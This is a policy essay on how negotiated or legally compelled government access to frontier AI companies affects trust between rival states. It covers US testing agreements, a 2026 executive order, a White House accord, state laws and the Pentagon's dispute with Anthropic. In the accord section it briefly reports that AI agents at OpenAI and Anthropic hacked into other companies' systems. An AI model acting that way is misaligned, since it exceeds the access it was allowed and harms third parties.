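# Negotiated and legally compelled state access to AI companies, and what each does for trust between rival states

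## How a state can reassure a rival about a private AI company

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a small number of companies, called frontier developers. The company usually owns the model and decides who can examine it. Governments want to know what these models can do, partly for their own security and partly because other governments worry about the models. In the United States and Britain, officials find out mostly through contracts and voluntary agreements, such as those under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models. Chinese laws oblige companies to cooperate with the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The difference is one of emphasis, since the US and Britain also have powers to compel companies and China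 also buys by contract.

State access is a government's ability to obtain information, models, services or cooperation from a company. Access is negotiated when it rests on a contract or voluntary agreement that the company can refuse or leave, and compelled when the law requires it, with or without a court's review.

Whether state access is negotiated or compelled matters for reassurance between rival states, which means giving a rival good reason to believe that one is not doing what it fears. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe an extreme fear: foreign governments might come to believe that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and might take preventive action, up to war, even if no such advantage is technically possible. A more ordinary fear is that the other side's companies are cutting corners. In September 2026 the leaders of several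 AI companies called for slower development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote that tools for showing that a company keeps its word are essential where trust is so scarce, but that "the science of verification is nascent".

### Four steps

Suppose two governments have agreed on a rule of a kind that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use as an example. Developers must test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must deal with it before releasing the model on a large scale. One government then tells the other that its companies have complied. That statement can reassure only if four things work:

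1. The government learns the facts from the company.
2. The government may pass them on.
3. The government reports them truthfully.
4. The rival can tell that the report is truthful.

Onward disclosure is when a government passes what it has learned from a company to another state, or has the company do so. Secrecy law or a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement can block this, so a government may know that a company has behaved well but be unable to show anyone the evidence. A government may also tell the truth and not be believed, which does little more to reassure a rival than lying would.

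Negotiated and compelled access differ mainly in how well the government learns the facts. A company that can walk away from an agreement can also decide what to show, and officials who press too hard may lose their access. A legal duty removes that choice, at least on paper. It does not give a government the staff to understand what it receives, and Leicht and Singer think AI development is already moving faster than government oversight. The power to demand documents from a company also does not make a government more willing to be candid with a foreign rival. Differences in candour depend on other things, such as whether courts, journalists or the company itself can contradict an official statement.

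### What a rival infers

A compulsory access law can both help and hurt a government's efforts to reassure a rival. The rival may conclude that the government can know and control what its firms do, which makes the government's promises about them more credible. But the rival may also conclude that a firm's abilities and statements belong to its government. It will then count the firm's best model among the state's own capabilities, and it will not treat the firm's engineers as independent sources when they confirm what officials have said.

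Negotiated access can give a rival reasons for both trust and concern. If a firm can refuse its government, the army cannot automatically use its models, and the firm's confirmation of an official statement provides some independent evidence. But the same freedom suggests that the government may not know what the firm is doing and may be unable to stop it.

In practice, rivals may not treat a private AI company as separate from its state. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to US national security, describes China's ruling party as one that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If American officials share that view, a statement from a Chinese developer carries no more weight with them than one from Beijing. Chinese observers seem to have judged Western firms similarly, even though those firms operate under different laws. Xiao's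 research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the superhuman Go-playing program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, is quoted by Patell and Guest. It found that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

This evidence is thin because it is one case, about a game-playing program, and military researchers do not decide whether to trust a foreign government. Still, the inference has some basis. The US military has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI capabilities, with a ceiling of $200 million, and Leicht and Singer describe American AI companies as central collaborators in promoting national security. A company's legal right to refuse reassures a rival only to the extent that the rival expects the company to use it.

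### Costly signals

An official's announcement that the country's companies comply does little to reassure a rival, because a government hiding a violation would say the same thing. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk and look instead for costly signals, which are actions that a dishonest government would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they bear the cost up front, as in mobilizing troops. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and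 Cooperation*, applied costly signals to reassurance. The central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, though a laboratory leaves out most of what makes governments suspicious.

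Promising restraint appears harder than threatening force. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives several reasons. Voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind when the leader breaks a promise to a rival, and experiments have found that broken assurances do leaders less political damage than empty threats, or none. The usual peaceful gestures, such as cutting one's forces, also expose a state to danger from third parties, so even honest states hesitate to make them. And a rising state has a strong incentive to behave well while it is weak, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do later.

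Patell and Guest think this last problem is especially severe for AI. A state that expected a decisive lead and meant to abuse it would have the most to gain from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime, so it would willingly make any up-front sacrifice that an honest state would make. They see more promise in having a state put up something it recovers only by keeping its word, such as assets held in escrow, though they admit that such schemes have little precedent. Their argument concerns a lead large enough to threaten other states' existence. Where a rival is merely unsure about the other side's abilities and aims, they expect much weaker reassurance to be enough. The stakes are lower still when the claim is only that one company ran its safety tests.

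When a government publicly vouches for a company, the statement constrains the government only if someone could later expose it as false. Employees, journalists and the company itself are the most likely to do so. This is probably the best reason to expect governments to be more candid under negotiated access than under compelled access, because a company free to refuse its government is often also free to contradict it. But a company whose largest customers include the defence ministry may prefer to keep quiet, and a country with strong courts and a free press could compel access while leaving people free to contradict its officials.

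### Transparency and security

A state can make a statement believable by letting its rival check it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often decline to do this. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. If the first state stays closed, the watcher relies on spies and satellites and has a low probability of detecting arming. Opening up, by admitting inspectors for instance, raises that probability. The first state must be open enough that cheating would not be worthwhile, but not so open that the watcher learns of weaknesses that make attacking, or building up its own arms, more attractive than keeping the deal. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal. The model implies that they would always reach one, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether the first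 state was cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which made it look guilty. They argue that Iraq did this because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit the building of capital ships, which spies could count without inspectors entering the shipyards.

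The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors could learn at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. In one, civilian firms with no security role own the relevant facilities and a free press already reports on most public affairs, so inspectors would find few extra secrets. In the other, the military runs the facilities and the government conceals much of what goes on. The first country can safely allow far more openness. By this reasoning, a state with independent AI companies should find it easier to admit inspectors, but the advantage should shrink as those companies take on military work.

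Inspecting AI also carries a risk that counting warships did not, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model. Patell and Guest note that checking becomes particularly hard when developers want to keep their methods secret from the rivals doing the checking. The technology's civilian value adds to the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to curb competition over a military technology but do not want to give up its valuable civilian uses.

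Verification means checking a state's statement without relying on that state's word. It is more demanding than a confidence-building measure, an agreed step meant to reduce misreading between states without limiting arms. One such measure is the direct line that the US and China agreed in September 2026 for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The side that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declared computing was what the developer claimed, and rule out large-scale computing that nobody declared. A government with good access to a company may do well at the first task and still miss a hidden data center belonging to someone else.

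Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use features built into AI chips or devices attached to them, and developers or states could get around these until research makes substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on these sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how loyal insiders are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are somewhat more hopeful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that physical inspection of data centers can often stand in for technical methods that do not yet exist. Inspection would help with detection, but it requires the kind of openness that the trade-off makes risky.

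### A worked example

A small calculation shows how access and candour combine. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual country. Let *p* be the rival's belief, before it hears anything, that a company complies with an agreed rule. Let *a* be the chance that the company's government would detect a violation, and *c* the chance that it would admit one it had detected. A compliant company always gets a clean report. A violator gets a bad report only if its government both detects the violation and admits it, which happens with probability *ac*. By Bayes' rule, the rival's belief after a clean report should be

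*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *ac*)).

If *p* is 0.5, then out of 100 companies, 50 comply and 50 do not, on average. If the government detects half of all violations under negotiated access and admits 90% of those it detects, it reports an average of 22.5 violators. The other 27.5 receive clean reports, as do the 50 compliant companies, so a clean report means compliance about 65% of the time. If the government detects 95% of violations under compelled access but admits only 30% of those it detects, an average of 35.75 violators receive clean reports, and a clean report means compliance about 58% of the time.

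| | Detection (*a*) | Admission (*c*) | Belief after a clean report | Belief if an independent check also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Compelled access | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The last column adds a check that catches half of all violations, whatever the government reports. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to a company's internal models and logs, might provide such a check if the rival trusted them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such evaluators for overseeing AI companies. Without any government report, the check would raise the rival's belief from 0.50 to 0.67, slightly more than either government's report does alone.

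Detection and candour affect the rival's belief only through their product, so if either is zero, that belief does not change. With candour (*c*) at 0.3, even perfect detection would raise belief only to 0.59. With *c* at 0.9, increasing detection from 0.5 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.87, so a candid government has much to gain from better access.

The ranking of the two systems depends almost entirely on the assumed gap in candour. If the compelling government admitted 47% of the violations it found, instead of 30%, the two would tie. The example also gives both systems the same starting belief, which is questionable. A company that expects its government to catch violations may be more likely to comply. If that raised the rival's starting belief under compelled access from 0.5 to 0.6, a clean report would bring it to about 0.68 and reverse the ranking. But if the government itself ordered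 the violation, it would be very unlikely to admit it, and a clean report would barely change the rival's belief.

The example makes other simplifications that matter. Like Coe and Vaynman's model, it assumes there are no false alarms. It combines honesty and legal permission to disclose in *c*. It assumes that the independent check does not miss the same violations as the government, although a company skilled at hiding violations from one may well hide them from the other. It also assumes that the rival knows *a* and *c*, but nobody appears to have measured either for any government, and a suspicious rival will make its own guess.

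## The US agreements to test AI models before release

Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers to submit new models for federal testing. US officials learn about unreleased models mainly through agreements with the developers, the first of which date from August 2024, and through an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. These arrangements largely determine *a* in the example above, the chance that the US government would detect a violation by an American company.

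### The testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that courts often cannot enforce. The memoranda gave the institute a framework for receiving major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentioned no duty for the companies to adopt these suggestions or to hold back a model that tested badly.

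The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the testing agreements remained in place. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which does not specify the changed terms. The announcement emphasized national security and "the state of international AI competition", whereas the institute's 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research.

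Under these agreements, developers supply the government with models that the public cannot yet use, often in versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Access to these versions matters because a finished model refuses many dangerous requests. Testers who work only with the finished model learn how well it refuses, but may learn little about what it could do for someone who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions that would be dangerous to publish. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI convenes.

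By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by company, date or result, and the total appears to include assessments made after release. The figure therefore cannot be used to calculate what share of new frontier models CAISI tested before release.

The texts of the two 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated versions and the three agreements of May 2026 are all unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies promised to submit every major model or only those they choose, how early they must do so, or how much notice they must give before leaving. NIST's word "frequently" suggests that developers sometimes keep the safeguards on. Its announcements do not mention access to training data, records of computing use, or models that a company builds only for its own staff. Some of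 the agreements may cover these things, but a rival government has no reason to assume so.

The omissions matter more for reassuring a rival state than for ordinary safety testing. A test of a submitted model measures what that model can do. It does not check declared computing or rule out undeclared computing, the two jobs Baker and colleagues set for inspectors, so it cannot show that the developer has no stronger model.

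A company that leaves its agreement seems to face no formal penalty, since NIST announced none and describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. But CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI, and the company would have to explain its decision to officials who may also be its customers.

CAISI has published some of its work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes issued joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The joint reports show that the agreements allow onward disclosure to an ally, at least when the companies consent. But a Chinese official might conclude from the DeepSeek evaluation that the same office tests American models in confidence and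 criticizes Chinese ones in public.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its model Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials who had preferred to leave AI companies alone, according to NPR's account in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The White House prepared an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. In May it dropped plans to sign the order when Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The final version shortened the review period to 30 days.

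Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a framework that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development.
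3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports described them as the 30 days before public release, which would normally come later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still be within the framework. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the order. The government would have to rely mainly on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

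Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading the framework as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray was not sure that this settles the matter. It subtitled its client alert, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications" and pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" that the order builds. Companies might also face commercial pressure to take part. If most large developers had joined, a hospital or bank choosing an AI security tool might wonder why one had not. But a sufficiently successful company could ignore that pressure.

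The order allows officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but makes no provision for sharing them with the public or another state. Government access to covered models is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the benchmarking process is classified. If the tests found that a model was harmless, American officials could tell Beijing so, but to show the evidence they would probably need to declassify it and get the developer's consent.

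The choice of the NSA creates a further problem. The agency has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability because it breaks into foreign computer networks itself. To a Chinese official, the framework could look like a way for American spies to get the best hacking tools a month before anyone else outside the company. The order does call for limits on how the government uses the models, but a rival cannot read them or check whether the NSA keeps to them. So the US government probably learns more about its companies under the June framework, but China also has more reason to be afraid.

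### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document at the White House that he called "morally binding". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump published the text on his social media site the same day, so anyone can read it, unlike the testing agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Superintelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

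NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories besides Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The list includes Meta and Nvidia, although neither appears in NIST's announcements of 2024 and May 2026. It does not include Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May.

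The companies committed to four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes as layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The controls should also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways", in the wording that The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) quotes.
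2. Internal monitoring by staff with enough authority to make the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A committee of the company's board that reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The companies did not agree to give the government a model, a test result or an audit report under any of these steps, and the reports go to their own boards. The accord is therefore a smaller concession than the testing agreements, even though the president signed it himself. It also has no announced means of enforcement. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump explained that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company that dropped out would suffer some embarrassment. NPR noted that some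 of the steps repeat what the companies were already doing or had already promised.

Academics disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought that it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Robin Jia, at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the danger. The incidents support the skeptics' view to some extent, since they happened at companies that already had internal controls. The signatories wrote that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

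Trump first spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the companies. At the start of October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, White House "AI czar", with a task force that had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

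The task force met the six companies on December 3 and set deadlines, which the White House announced, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. None of these deadlines has passed.

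The external auditor could matter most to a rival, because it comes closest to the independent check in the earlier example. For that, however, an auditor under the accord would have to be much more independent, and disclose much more, than the announced terms require. The company hires the auditor and receives its reports. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law makes listed companies publish the auditor's opinion, and investors can sue an auditor who signs off on false accounts. The signatories have announced nothing similar for AI.

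### CAISI's independence

While the White House was adding these arrangements, it was also becoming more involved in running CAISI. Around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both the invitation and the planned move to a report by the news site The Information. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's instruction that agencies stop using the term "artificial intelligence". CAISI here refers to the center under both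 names.

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Closer ties to the White House could make the testing more useful inside the government, because warnings would reach senior officials faster. But they lower *c*, the chance that the government admits a violation it has found. Outsiders can check the work of a standards agency that publishes its methods, and its scientists risk their professional reputations if they shade a result. Both safeguards are weaker in an office that answers informally to the president's staff. There is no evidence that anyone has altered or suppressed a test result, but a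 rival has to estimate *c* from the outside, and could reasonably estimate it lower after the changes of 2026.

### State laws and a proposal for a federal one

State legislatures have meanwhile started to turn some of the promises into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

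New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it also covers large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires published safety frameworks, but allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 315 thus requires what the September accord only requests, though more than a year later.

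These fines are small for companies of this size, but under the laws a company can no longer drop the commitment when it becomes inconvenient, and lying about it is an offence. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. In Fearon's terms, this ties a company's hands a little, because a false public statement now exposes it to a penalty later. A foreign government can read the published frameworks and see whether the state attorney general ever brings a case.

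SB 53 also covers the internal use of models, which the federal announcements leave out. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The companies write these summaries themselves. CAISI's access to the models provides more revealing evidence, but it is voluntary. The paperwork required by California is also not meant for foreigners. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

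The state laws may not last. Soon after the June order, the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies would again be bound mainly by their own promises. Duball reported in September that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Johnson said then that an earlier House report on AI had already been "rendered obsolete" by the technology.

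Amodei made the most detailed recent case for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

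Such a law would fill most of the gaps in the present agreements. Evaluators inside a company could see internal models that nobody submits for testing, and officials with the power to block training would have to know about a training run before it starts. The law would also let Washington keep promises it makes to a rival about US companies, which it cannot do with any confidence now.

Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, usually by shutting out competitors. The charge has some merit, because a company of Anthropic's size can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller developer can, and a leading developer benefits when its competitors have to wait. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic, and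 it would be strange for a company that only wanted an advantage to request a power to block training. The objection is stronger against details of the plan, such as the size at which the rules begin to apply, than against outside testing itself. It also has little bearing on whether the plan would reassure a rival state, which will care whether inspectors get in and what they can see, whatever the motives of the people who asked for them.

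### How much voluntary testing should persuade a rival

The main objection to treating voluntary tests as evidence is that a developer with something to hide need not submit the model in question. Suppose that CAISI's tests catch 90% of the violations in the models it receives, and that the government admits 90% of what it finds. If half of violating models reach CAISI, the chance that it finds a violation, *a*, is 0.45, and a clean report raises a rival's belief from 0.50 to about 0.63. If only a fifth reach it, the belief rises to 0.54, and even perfect tests would raise it only to 0.55. If the law required submission and 90% arrived, the belief would rise to 0.79. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that a firm rule about which models to submit would persuade a rival much more than better test methods, on which CAISI spends much of its effort.

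CAISI might fix some of this without a law by publishing a list of the models it had tested and the dates it received them. A missing model would then be easy to notice, which would make it awkward for a developer to skip the tests. A rival could also ask why the model was missing. The companies might accept a list more readily than a legal duty, since it need not reveal any results. No such list is public at present.

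Defenders of the voluntary system can reply, with some truth, that a company free to refuse its government is a more independent witness. But that freedom adds little when the company confirms a clean report about itself, because a company that broke the rules wants the clean report as much as its government does. An employee who speaks up is more useful in this case, so the whistleblower protection in SB 53 is relevant to foreign governments too.

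The reply works better when the rival's question is about the government. China may want to know whether American agencies have turned a commercial model into a weapon, or ordered a developer to build one in secret. A developer that does not want to do these things has a reason to object, and it can do so without breaking the law if it is free to leave the agreement. American executives seem to feel free to disagree with the administration. Standing with Trump on the day of the accord, Amodei told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. Two months later he was campaigning for a law that the president did not want.

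A suspicious reader could find evidence the other way. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, and that AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors. Google, Meta and SpaceX sponsored the launch of a government chatbot on the day their leaders signed the accord. A Chinese analyst who already regards American firms as an arm of the state could cite all this as support, though it doesn't prove that the companies would lie for the administration.

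Secrecy limits the companies' value as witnesses to the government's conduct. A developer would learn much of the useful information, such as what the NSA did with a model during its 30 days, in classified settings. Its executives generally cannot tell a foreign government what happened in a test, though they can refuse to take part in another.

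## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the US power to compel

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force the company to supply them under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but instead shut it out of military work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether he could do that. US officials evidently have powers over AI companies beyond contracts, although they have hardly used their strongest power to learn what those companies are doing.

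### From a contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

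In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military and other federal work. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

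Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. If the company was unhelpful during that time, he wrote, he would "make them comply, with major civil and criminal consequences to follow". Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company under two statutes. No other American company has received this designation, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

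Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the government could not coherently treat Claude as both too important to do without and too risky to keep. (Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) Lin made much the same point in August. These two judgments about Claude conflict, but they fit together as bargaining tactics because each made it harder for Anthropic to refuse. Endrias and Rozenshtein called the strategy something close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry" and thought it would discourage other developers from negotiating terms that the Pentagon dislikes.

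### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. Title I lets the president require any company that can fill a defence order to accept it and fill it ahead of other orders. The Pentagon routinely attaches this priority to ordinary military contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willful refusal to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

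Title I clearly lets the government have its orders filled first. Whether it also lets the government rewrite a supplier's terms is unsettled, and lawyers have reasonable arguments on each side. The government could argue that the Act covers services, that Anthropic can provide this one, and that the two restrictions are only written terms. Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy and cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model. An order to supply the same model on different terms would require no new engineering.

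The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could argue that usage limits are among its regular terms, since its commercial customers accept them too. The Pentagon could answer that the company had already negotiated special terms for the military, so the limits were not fixed. The Commerce Department could also amend the rules.

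The government's position would be weaker if it needed a different model and not just different contract terms. Claude's training makes it refuse some requests whatever the contract permits, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like conventional software and has to train a replacement. Ordering a model without those refusals would arguably mean ordering a product that Anthropic does not sell. The company could also argue that making its staff retrain the model interfered with its freedom of speech. Title I looks more likely to override a restriction in a contract than one trained into the model. Hegseth never issued the order, so neither court had to decide the question.

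### Section 705 and the reporting duty of 2023

A priority order gets the government a service but little information about the supplier. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as necessary to administer the Act or to study whether US industry can meet defence needs.

The government has used this power for AI disclosure once. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe:

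- their current and planned training, and how they secured it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous or unintended behaviour out of a model.

Anyone who had or was acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Commerce surveyed companies in 2024 and proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

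For a rival state, such reports could be more informative than CAISI's tests, which cover only the models that developers submit. Officials learn of a planned training run before the model exists, and a list of large clusters helps them rule out undeclared computing. But the companies wrote the reports themselves, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run would have left it out. Section 705 would have let officials inspect premises and question staff under oath to catch such omissions, but the 2023 order set up no such inspections.

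Section 705 also limits disclosure of what companies report. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its information unless the president finds that keeping it secret is contrary to the interest of national defence. That decision is the president's alone, so a president who wanted to show Beijing evidence about American training runs could authorize it over the companies' objections. Under a negotiated agreement, the government would probably need each company's consent. In this respect, compelled access could make it easier for the US to be open with China.

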